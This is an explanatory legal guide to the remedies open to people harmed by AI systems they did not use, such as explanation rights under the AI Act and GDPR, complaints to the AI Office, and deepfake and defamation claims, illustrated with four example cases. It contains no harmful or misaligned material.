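# Legal rights of people harmed by AI systems they did not choose to use

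## Who counts as an affected person, and what the law can offer

In the law of artificial intelligence (AI), an affected person is anyone on whom an AI system has an effect, whether or not they use it. Many never use the system themselves. For example, a lender may run their application through scoring software, or a stranger may type their name into a chatbot, without their agreement and perhaps without their knowing that software was involved. The term comes from the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU. Affected people can also turn to broader EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on the use of information about people; the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online platforms; and the rules on liability for damage. In the United States, they can turn to separate federal and state statutes and to judge-made law on injury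 and reputation.

Four examples cover most situations. The applicant is a woman whose bank rejects her mortgage application after an AI system scores her as a poor risk. The person described is a man with no criminal record whom a chatbot names as a convicted thief when a neighbour asks about him. The person depicted is a student who finds a nude image of herself online that a classmate generated with AI from her holiday photograph. The bystander is a retired man whose home computer a stranger hacks and wipes with the help of an AI model.

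### What it means to have no contract

Someone who signs up for a chatbot enters into a contract with the company behind it. She can hold the company to the promises in its terms of service, and consumer law adds protection if she pays. She also has an account with a record of what she typed and the chatbot's replies.

The four people have none of this. The applicant deals with her bank but not with the company that built the scoring system, and the bank may never have mentioned the software. The man described may learn of his invented conviction only by accident, and he cannot open the neighbour's chat to prove it. The student may not know which tool her classmate used. Identifying the tool is harder when one company's model is built into other companies' apps. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) has filed a class action, a suit by a few people on behalf of many, for three victims whose real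 photographs were used to make sexual images of children. The suit alleges that people made and spread such images with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, partly through outside apps that license it.

Having no contract can also help. Terms of service often contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, along with a limit on the company's liability and a clause fixing where any lawsuit must take place. A person who agreed to nothing has, as a rule, given up nothing. (American courts do sometimes hold a non-signer to an arbitration clause, mostly when she sues on the contract herself or has taken benefits under it.)

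In lawsuits against xAI and its sister company X, judges have declined to hold users to terms that were not displayed clearly enough. In *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, which Goldman (2026) reviews in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, consumers say that the company tricked them into subscriptions that renew automatically. The company invoked its arbitration clause, but a California judge refused to enforce it in October 2026 because the user had not had clear enough notice of it. The judge has not yet decided whether the subscriptions broke consumer law (Tech Times UK, *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation*, 2026). In August, a federal judge in San Jose declined to send another Grok user's privacy suit to Texas, because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen displayed the terms conspicuously enough to form a contract (PPC Land, 2026).

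Those users won because of how a screen was designed, and a company can change that design. Other account holders have lost. An order published by Counsel Stack (2026) transferred a man's suit against X to Texas, following an earlier decision about the forum clause in X's account terms. He had not opposed the transfer.

Having an account with an AI company can complicate a person's lawsuit against it, even when the suit is over what other users did. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleges that Grok let users make sexual images of her, including one that altered a photograph of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini, according to Newsday. The same day, xAI countersued her in Texas for breaching her user agreement, which it says requires suits against the company to be filed in federal court there, the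 San Mateo Daily Journal reported. St. Clair argues that the terms don't apply to images made of her without her consent, because she is not suing over her own use of the platform, according to Fortune (2026). In July, the New York judge declined to pause the transfer of her case to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

A group of women with similar claims has fared better so far. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California judge refused to pause or transfer their proposed class action. The parties in that case had also argued over old accounts. KQED reports that one plaintiff opened an account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions. Goldman, a law professor, told KQED that courts are "inconsistent on this issue". A student who has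 never had an account should be able to avoid this argument.

### Provider, deployer, system and model

The AI Act places different duties on the company that makes an AI product and the organisation that uses it, so an affected person needs to know which is which. Suppose a developer trains a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to write and answer questions. This is a general-purpose AI model, which the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines as a model with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface (artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy). Once the developer adds a chat window, the result is a chatbot, which is an AI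 system because it infers from what people type how to produce outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions.

The developer is the provider of both because it places them on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for them. A bank whose staff use the chatbot to sift loan applications is a deployer, the Act's word for whoever uses an AI system in a professional capacity. If the bank commissions a loan assistant built on the developer's model and runs it under the bank's own name, the bank also becomes a downstream provider, meaning a provider whose system has a model built into it. The developer remains the provider of the underlying model.

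Two further categories decide how heavy the duties are. A high-risk AI system is one used for a purpose the Act lists as sensitive in Annex III, such as hiring or credit assessment, or one that serves as a safety part of certain regulated products. A general-purpose model "with systemic risk" is one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and whose effects could spread widely. This is the Act's nearest category to "frontier models", the industry's name for the most capable general-purpose models. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, have no category of their own, but the European Commission expects an agent typically to contain a general-purpose model and to count as an AI system. This matters to the bystander because an agent could do the damage without a human attacker.

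The student's classmate is neither a provider nor a deployer. The definition of a deployer excludes anyone using an AI system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", a boundary that *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) says needs careful analysis. For the student, the AI Act therefore mainly governs the company behind the image tool. Any claim against the classmate has to rest on other law, such as criminal law or national privacy law.

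### "Affected persons" in the AI Act

*Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those to whom the EU AI Act applies. Coverage depends on location rather than citizenship, so a Brazilian student in Lyon is covered. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the system's output inside it. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it exempts much open-source software unless the system is high-risk or falls under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

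The Act does not define an affected person. In the amended list of definitions, which Eduverse reproduces in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the phrase appears only in the definition of "AI literacy". The European Parliament's June 2023 negotiating position, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, described an affected person as any natural person or group "subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system". A companion amendment would have brought such people within the Act only if the system had an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. The final law includes neither wording.

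The gap probably matters less than it seems to, because the articles that give people rights set their own conditions. Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" complain if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, whether or not they were affected. Article 86 gives an "affected person" a right to an explanation, but only if a deployer made a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. Of the four people, only the applicant can point to such a decision.

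Affected persons also keep the rights they already had. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves the GDPR, the DSA's liability rules, consumer law and product safety law in force, and the European Commission's *Recital 170* presents the complaint as an addition to existing remedies under EU and national law. The AI Act itself is not settled. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for Annex III systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. It also added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes them as covering the generation of sexual deepfakes.

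### Four things to ask for

An affected person can ask for an explanation, for a correction or removal, for action by a public authority, or for money or an order from a court. People often confuse these remedies, and asking for the wrong one can waste months.

An explanation comes from the organisation that used the system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the applicant can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes lenders give reasons for refusing credit, and some state privacy laws, including California's, give residents access to their data. An explanation does not get the applicant her mortgage and is mostly useful for what she can do next.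 A business manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), describes it as "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

An affected person can ask whoever holds the information or hosts the image to correct or remove it. The GDPR gives people the right to have wrong data corrected (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, to have data erased (Article 17). The DSA requires hosting services to accept notices about illegal content. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including fabricated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant dispute errors in her credit file. If the student's request succeeds, her picture is taken down, but she receives no money and the tool that made it keeps working as before.

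A complaint is a request for a public authority to look into a breach. (American lawyers also use the word for the document that opens a lawsuit.) In the EU, complaints under the AI Act go to a market surveillance authority, those under the GDPR to a data protection authority, and those under the DSA to a Digital Services Coordinator. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes reports about unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission takes charges of job discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

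Authorities can impose fines, which individuals cannot, but these fines do not compensate the people harmed. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, fines for practices that the AI Act prohibits can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Minnesota has banned apps and websites that generate non-consensual sexual images since 1 August 2026, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Under the AI Act, the number of affected persons and the damage they suffered help determine the size of a fine, but the Act gives them no share of it.

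A person has to go to court to get money that a company will not pay voluntarily. A court can award damages and can order the company to do something or to stop. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation when a breach of that law causes them damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of private data. American claims mostly rest on state law. The man described could sue for defamation, and the bystander could sue for negligence or product liability.

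Before a court will hear a lawsuit, the person bringing it must show standing, meaning a legal interest or injury. In American federal courts, Article III of the Constitution requires a real injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. Complaints under the EU AI Act seem to have no such requirement. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), reads Article 85 as requiring no specific interest or proof of damage, and adds that a company could file a complaint against a competitor.

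The other condition is a private right of action, which is a right, granted by a law, for individuals to sue those who break it. Legislatures often leave enforcement to officials instead. Even someone plainly harmed by a deceptive practice cannot sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC enforces it. The same is true of the removal duty in the Take It Down Act. Victims may still have a claim for the same conduct under another law. The AI Act is closer to these statutes than to the GDPR. Its section on remedies covers complaints, explanations and whistleblower protection, but includes no right to compensation.

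The table lists the main laws behind each request. Some apply only in certain cases, such as when personal data is involved or the person lives in a particular state.

| | Explanation | Correction or removal | Action by an authority | Money or a court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | EU: AI Act Art. 86; GDPR Art. 15. US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act (loans) | EU: GDPR Art. 16. US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | EU: AI Act Art. 85; GDPR Art. 77. US: Title VII (jobs); Equal Credit Opportunity Act (loans) | EU: GDPR Art. 82; national discrimination law. US: Title VII (jobs); Equal Credit Opportunity Act (loans) |
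| The person described | EU: GDPR Art. 15. US: state privacy law | EU: GDPR Arts. 16 and 17. US: state privacy law | EU: GDPR Art. 77; AI Act Art. 85. US: FTC Act | EU: GDPR Art. 82; national defamation law. US: state defamation law |
| The person depicted | EU: GDPR Art. 15. US: state privacy law | EU: DSA Art. 16; GDPR Art. 17. US: Take It Down Act | EU: AI Act Art. 85; DSA Art. 53; GDPR Art. 77. US: Take It Down Act; state bans such as Minnesota's | EU: GDPR Art. 82; national privacy law. US: state privacy and injury law |
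| The bystander | EU: GDPR Art. 15. US: state privacy law | EU: GDPR Art. 17 and DSA Art. 16, if stolen data appears online. US: no general law | EU: AI Act Art. 85; GDPR Art. 77. US: FTC Act | EU: Product Liability Directive; national negligence law. US: state negligence and product liability law |

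## Asking for an explanation in the European Union

A mortgage applicant whose bank has turned her down could use two EU rights to find out why. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain AI systems, even if a member of staff makes the final decision. The GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone or nearly alone. For now, she should rely first on the GDPR, because it has applied since 2018 and the EU's highest court has explained what it requires, whereas lawyers can still dispute whether Article 86 applies yet.

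### What Article 86 covers

Article 86 requires only the bank, as the deployer, to explain the decision. The company that built the scoring system and the developer of any general-purpose model inside it have no duty to the applicant under this article.

Article 86 applies only if the bank relied on what a high-risk AI system produced, and only if Annex III covers that system. The system need not have made the decision alone, so the applicant can qualify even if a loan officer read the score and then refused her. Annex III's entry on credit assessment does not cover systems for detecting financial fraud. Steptoe notes that Article 86 also excludes one group of Annex III systems, the safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

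A provider can sometimes argue that a system on the list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it only does a narrow clerical task. The provider must document that assessment before selling the system, and under the Digital Omnibus on AI, national authorities should be able to ask for it. Providers cannot make this argument for systems that profile people by using personal data to evaluate things like their finances or behaviour, as credit scoring does.

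The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, "in a way that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant should say which right she thinks is at stake, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, but because the test is what she considers harmful, she does not have to prove that the bank violated it.

If she meets these conditions, the bank must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A useful answer would tell her whether a low score led straight to a refusal or whether an officer weighed it against her income and savings. Article 86 sets no deadline and does not settle how much the bank must reveal about how the system works. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026)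 that an explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86. The article also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, and in lending it often does. For personal loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets people demand an explanation of a credit check that involves automated processing of their data. That directive does not cover mortgages, but the GDPR does. A comment that the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc published before the AI Act was adopted called the added value of the new right "questionable" if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but concluded that the new right could still be useful. It is probably most useful when a human decision-maker really did weigh the system's output,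 because the GDPR right is weakest there.

None of this helps an applicant who does not know that the bank used an AI system. Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them, but the Omnibus postponed this rule to 2 December 2027. Until then, the applicant may have to ask the bank whether it used such a system.

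### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. For Annex III systems, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready in time. Those sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, the requirements it must meet, and most of the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in the remedies section of Chapter IX, as the European Commission's consolidated text shows, and the Omnibus did not amend or postpone it.

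The applicant can argue that the right has been available since August 2026. Lawmakers postponed specific parts of the Act, and Article 86 was not one of them. Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and credit scoring is on that list. A bank also does not need a technical standard to explain why it refused a loan.

The bank can reply that no system is yet high-risk in law. Article 6(2) classifies the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk, but it belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027. On this view, Article 86 applies to no system until then.

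Article 111(2), which deals with older systems, strengthens the bank's case. As amended, it provides that "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers, and "this Regulation" includes Article 86. Every scoring system banks use today came onto the market before December 2027. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore exempts the bank from Article 86 today, and may continue to do so for years if the system's design does not change significantly.

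The exemption could also cover systems that banks have not yet bought. According to a recital in the Omnibus, once a provider has lawfully placed one unit on the market, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design does not change. A bank could therefore buy a product in 2029 that first went on sale in 2026 and still claim the exemption. However, providers and deployers must bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030.

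A court might read Article 111(2) more narrowly, because the recital is mostly about sparing providers from redesigning and recertifying their products, and giving an explanation requires neither. But the wording is broad, and the bank's argument seems stronger. The applicant loses nothing by citing Article 86 in her letter, but she should not rely on it alone.

In November 2024, a court in Sofia asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret Article 86 in a dispute over unpaid phone bills. A telecoms company had sued a customer, who argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic method of calculating fees, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The 17 questions, set out in the CJEU's *Case C-806/24, Yettel Bulgaria* (2025), include whether a judge may demand the source code and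 the algorithm behind such a bill. The case was a weak test of Article 86 because billing phone customers is not a use listed in Annex III.

The same Sofia court sent a second request in the same dispute in July 2025. The CJEU dismissed it in December as manifestly inadmissible because it did not contain enough information (CJEU, *Case C-502/25, Yettel Bulgaria II*, 2026). In May 2026, Smith still treated the first request as awaiting a decision (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, 2026).

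Smith also discussed another request from Sofia, in a dispute between two insurers over an expert report produced with the help of software. Smith thought that neither case could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet". The insurers' case may prove more useful to the applicant than the case about phone bills. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending and reports that the Sofia court asks how much explanation Article 86 requires. The court also asks whether a national court can seek an interpretation of rules that do not apply yet, and whether the Act applies to relationships that began earlier but still have effects.

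### The GDPR and scores that decide for the bank

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

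Lenders rarely work entirely by computer, though, and many buy scores from credit agencies. The CJEU dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which elements it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority in October 2018 and went to court after it rejected her complaint in June 2020.

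SCHUFA's position would have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender that made the decision generally would not know how the agency had produced the score. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court in OQ's case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases.

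A credit agency, as well as the bank, may therefore owe the applicant an explanation. The ruling depends on how the bank uses the score. If loan officers often lend to people with poor scores and turn down people with good ones, the score probably does not decide the outcome, and Article 22 would not apply. The applicant cannot see how the bank uses the score, so she has reason to ask.

Regulators have started to apply the ruling, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes. In September 2025, after complaints initiated by the privacy group noyb, the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on one consumer's scores for automated decisions unless that consumer agrees. The order protects only that consumer, but others can make the same argument. Also in 2025, the Hamburg authority fined a financial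 company that had rejected credit card applications automatically and then failed to explain the refusals properly.

The law is less clear about how serious a refusal has to be. A refused mortgage clearly qualifies, because a GDPR recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. But an Austrian consumer association has sued a mail-order company for automatically restricting how customers can pay. In August 2025, Austria's Supreme Court asked the CJEU in that case whether refusing to let someone pay in instalments affects them significantly enough to qualify (CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU's top court to clarify rules*; the Oberster Gerichtshof's *Zaak C-568/25*, 2025).

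### What counts as an explanation

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved in the assessment. The company argued in court that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose anything more, and it lost in October 2019.

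CK still got no explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the court ruling in her favour, but the city refused, saying the company had already told her enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU.

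In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

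The ruling also limits companies' use of trade secrets as grounds for refusing an explanation. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot fix the outcome in advance. Austrian law did so by excluding access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes that provision as illegal under EU law. The ruling helps applicants, but it came more than five years after CK had first won in court.

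Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead, and to let them refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. These proposals were part of the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI but separate from it, and the Omnibus of July 2026 does not amend the GDPR. Anyone about to write a request should check whether the proposals have since become law.

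### Writing the request

The table compares the two rights.

| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The deployer, such as the bank | The controller: the bank, or a credit agency if the bank draws strongly on its score |
| Which software | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Any software that processes personal data |
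| If a person made the final decision | Still applies | May apply if that person drew strongly on the software's result |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant, and in her view harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | Legal or similarly significant |
| What she can learn | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Which of her data counted, and the procedure and principles actually applied |
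| Human review | Not included | Usually included |
| Deadline | None | One month; the controller can extend it by two |
| Available now | Doubtful before 2 December 2027, and for some systems later | Yes |

The applicant does not know how her bank reached its decision, so her letter should cover both possibilities. It could read:

> You refused my mortgage application on 17 November 2026. Please tell me whether software scored or assessed it, who supplied the software or the score, and whether a member of staff could have decided differently. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, please send me a copy of the personal data you used, including any score, and tell me where you obtained it. Under Article 15(1)(h), please explain which of my data affected the result and how, and what difference in that data would have changed the result. If you believe that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply because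 a person made the decision, please tell me what that person considered besides the score. In that case I also request, under Article 86 of the AI Act, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of your decision. I am concerned that the decision was discriminatory. If you are withholding anything as a trade secret, please say what it is and give it to the data protection authority or court so that they can decide whether I may see it. Please also have a member of staff review the refusal.

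If a credit agency supplied the score, she should send the agency a version of the same letter. The request is normally free.

Suppose the bank replies that it "considered a range of financial and demographic factors under a proprietary model, in line with our lending policy". This is a poor answer, and close to the one CK received. The bank has not told the applicant which of her data it used, so she cannot check them for mistakes. Nor has it told her which factors counted against her or whether anyone looked at her file. The bank must explain its decision even if the model is proprietary. A twenty-page technical description of the model would also be a poor answer, because it would give her too much detail.

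A good answer can be short. The bank might write that the score was based on her income, existing debts and payment history, that a missed card payment in March lowered it most, and that she would have passed without that entry. It might add that the officer could have overridden the score but saw no reason to. If she did not miss that payment, she can then have the entry corrected and ask the bank to decide again. If the bank does not reply, or will not improve a poor answer, she can complain to the data protection authority.

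### When a manager consults a general-purpose chatbot

Both rights are easiest to apply to software built for scoring people. But suppose the bank has no such software, and a branch manager pastes the applicant's file into a general-purpose chatbot, asks whether to lend to her, and refuses the loan after reading the reply.

The bank is still a deployer, but Article 86 is difficult to apply because the credit entry in Annex III covers systems *intended* for assessing creditworthiness, and it is the provider's intention that counts. A company that sells a chatbot for general use, or whose terms forbid credit decisions, can say that it never intended this use. Article 25 of the AI Act partly addresses the problem by placing a provider's duties on anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that gives all its branches a standard prompt for judging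 loan applications seems to fit that description, but it is much less clear that one manager typing one question does.

Article 25 has also been postponed. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, and the final ones are due by August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). For now, the applicant would probably fail under Article 86.

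Whether the GDPR helps the applicant depends on how the manager used the chatbot, not on what the chatbot is for. If he read the reply and then made up his own mind, the decision was not solely automated, and neither Article 22 nor the right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) helps her. If he asked for a yes or no and always follows the answer, she can argue from SCHUFA that the chatbot in effect made the decision. EU Law Radar makes a similar argument about the Bulgarian expert's software, commenting that on SCHUFA's test a human signature "proves very little". Her case differs from SCHUFA, where a separate company sent scores to lenders and the German court had evidence of what lenders normally did with them. She would need evidence of the manager's habits.

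Even if she wins that argument, the bank may struggle to explain the result. Nobody can yet reliably trace why a large language model gave a particular answer about a person. The manager could ask the chatbot to explain its answer, but the explanation might be plausible and still have little to do with how the chatbot produced the answer. That would not satisfy the CJEU, which requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied".

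A simpler option for the applicant is the basic right of access in Article 15, which covers her personal data whether or not a decision was automated. She can ask for a copy of what the manager typed about her and what the chatbot wrote back, if the bank still has the exchange or can retrieve it from the account. The bank may have to black out other people's data. The exchange will show whether the manager gave the chatbot the wrong income, or whether the reply counted her age or neighbourhood against her, but not how the model works. She should ask quickly, before anyone deletes the chat.

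## Filing a complaint under the AI Act

Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can report it to a market surveillance authority or, for some systems, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act at EU level. Complainants do not have to show that they were harmed, but they have very little control over what happens after they file.

### What Article 85 gives and what it leaves out

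The first sentence of Article 85, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), allows a person or organisation "having grounds to consider that there has been an infringement" to complain. The student's parents could complain about the tool that produced her image, and so could a charity with no connection to her. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists consumers, companies and public interest organisations among those who may use the AI Office's form. A complainant needs grounds, such as a screenshot or a letter from the company, but not proof.

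The second sentence of Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. Market surveillance is the system that EU countries use to check toys, machines and other products. Under Regulation 2019/1020, which governs it, authorities must choose what to inspect according to risk, and consumer complaints are only one of the sources they consider. A complaint under Article 85 therefore works like a tip about a faulty product.

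Article 85 does not require the authority to decide the complaint, and it sets no deadline. The complainant does not become a party to any investigation, so she has no right under the article to see the file or answer the company's defence. The article also gives her no compensation. National procedures may give her more rights, but the AI Act doesn't require them to. Complainants have stronger rights under the GDPR. A data protection authority must tell them the outcome, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

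### Choosing the authority

The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote Article 75(1), which divides supervision of AI systems between the EU's AI Office and the member states. The AI Office is now solely responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. It is also solely responsible for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which is one the Commission has designated under the DSA for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to PPC Land, these include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and Google Search.

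Some systems stay with national authorities even if their provider also made the model. The amended text on EUR-Lex lists:

- systems related to products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, insofar as they fall under Article 74(6), which deals with regulated financial services
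- systems used in the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to systems inside very large platforms and search engines.

The AI Office is responsible for providers, and for deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. Recital 31 of the Omnibus leaves all other deployers to national authorities. It gives no specific reason for this, but the rest of the recital seems to make the reason clear. Lawmakers centralised supervision because the AI Office already supervises the underlying models and because these systems reach people all over Europe. Neither reason applies much to, for example, a bank in Graz whose staff misuse a chatbot. A national authority is closer to the bank and may already supervise it.

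A complainant can find the right authority by answering these questions in order:

1. Does the complaint concern the general-purpose model itself, under Articles 53 to 55 of the Act? If so, she cannot use this route.
2. Does an EU institution or agency provide or use the system? If so, she should write to the European Data Protection Supervisor.
3. Is she complaining about an organisation that only uses the system and does not belong to the provider's group? If so, she should write to the national authority.
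4. Is the system a very large platform or search engine, or part of one? If so, she should write to the AI Office.
5. Did the provider, or another company in its group, also develop the underlying model? If not, she should write to the national authority. If so, she should write to the AI Office unless one of the exceptions applies.

The man a chatbot called a thief would reach the AI Office at the fifth question if the same company made the chatbot and its model. If the neighbour had used a different company's chatbot, built on the same model and sold under that company's name, the complaint would go to a national authority. Either complaint would probably fail because the AI Act does not require ordinary chatbots to be accurate about people, so he should use data protection law instead.

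An employer might reject a job applicant after using a CV-screening tool that a software company built on a model licensed from another company. Complaints about the software company and the employer would both go to a national authority. If the tool is part of LinkedIn, however, a complaint about LinkedIn goes to the AI Office, while a complaint about the employer still goes to the national authority. The applicant may then have to file both.

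For an image generator inside a platform, such as Grok on X, the student should write to the AI Office about the provider. Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, the "first point of entry" for AI inside very large platforms is the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The Commission opened a DSA investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the same recital, authorities may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the student should complain separately under each law and attach her evidence to each complaint.

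Article 85 does not specify which country's authority is the "relevant" one when several could act. It makes sense to start with the authority in the country where the harm occurred, because each authority supervises its own national market.

### The AI Office's complaint tool

The AI Office takes complaints through an online form. According to the European Commission, complainants must name the country where the incident occurred, describe the alleged breach in detail and give their contact details. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The form does not cover breaches of national law or other EU laws, so a complaint based only on the GDPR will fail. It also excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which have a separate channel open only to companies that build on someone else's model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose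 AI models*, 2026).

A useful description names the company and the product, gives dates, and identifies the duty the company seems to have broken, so that an official has specific claims to check. For example, the student might write that on 4 December 2026 a named app produced the attached picture of her, that the file seems to carry no machine-readable mark, and that she believes this breaches Article 50(2).

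After submitting the form, the complainant receives a reference number to quote in later messages. The AI Office tells her if the complaint falls outside its remit. If she has agreed in advance, it may pass the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights. She should normally agree, because the rules on who supervises what are easy to misread. PPC Land found that the Commission's own page for the tool leaves out the exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions. Someone who relied on that page could complain to the AI Office about a bank's own system when the complaint belongs with her national financial regulator.

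Complaints cannot be anonymous. The AI Office promises to treat them confidentially, but a company under investigation has a right to see the file, with limits for confidential information. PPC Land reports that, according to the privacy statement for the downstream providers' channel, companies may find complainants' personal data in the file, and the Commission keeps that data for ten years after closing the file. A person who fears the company may want to ask how the AI Office will protect her identity before she sends anything sensitive, or ask an organisation to complain in its own name.

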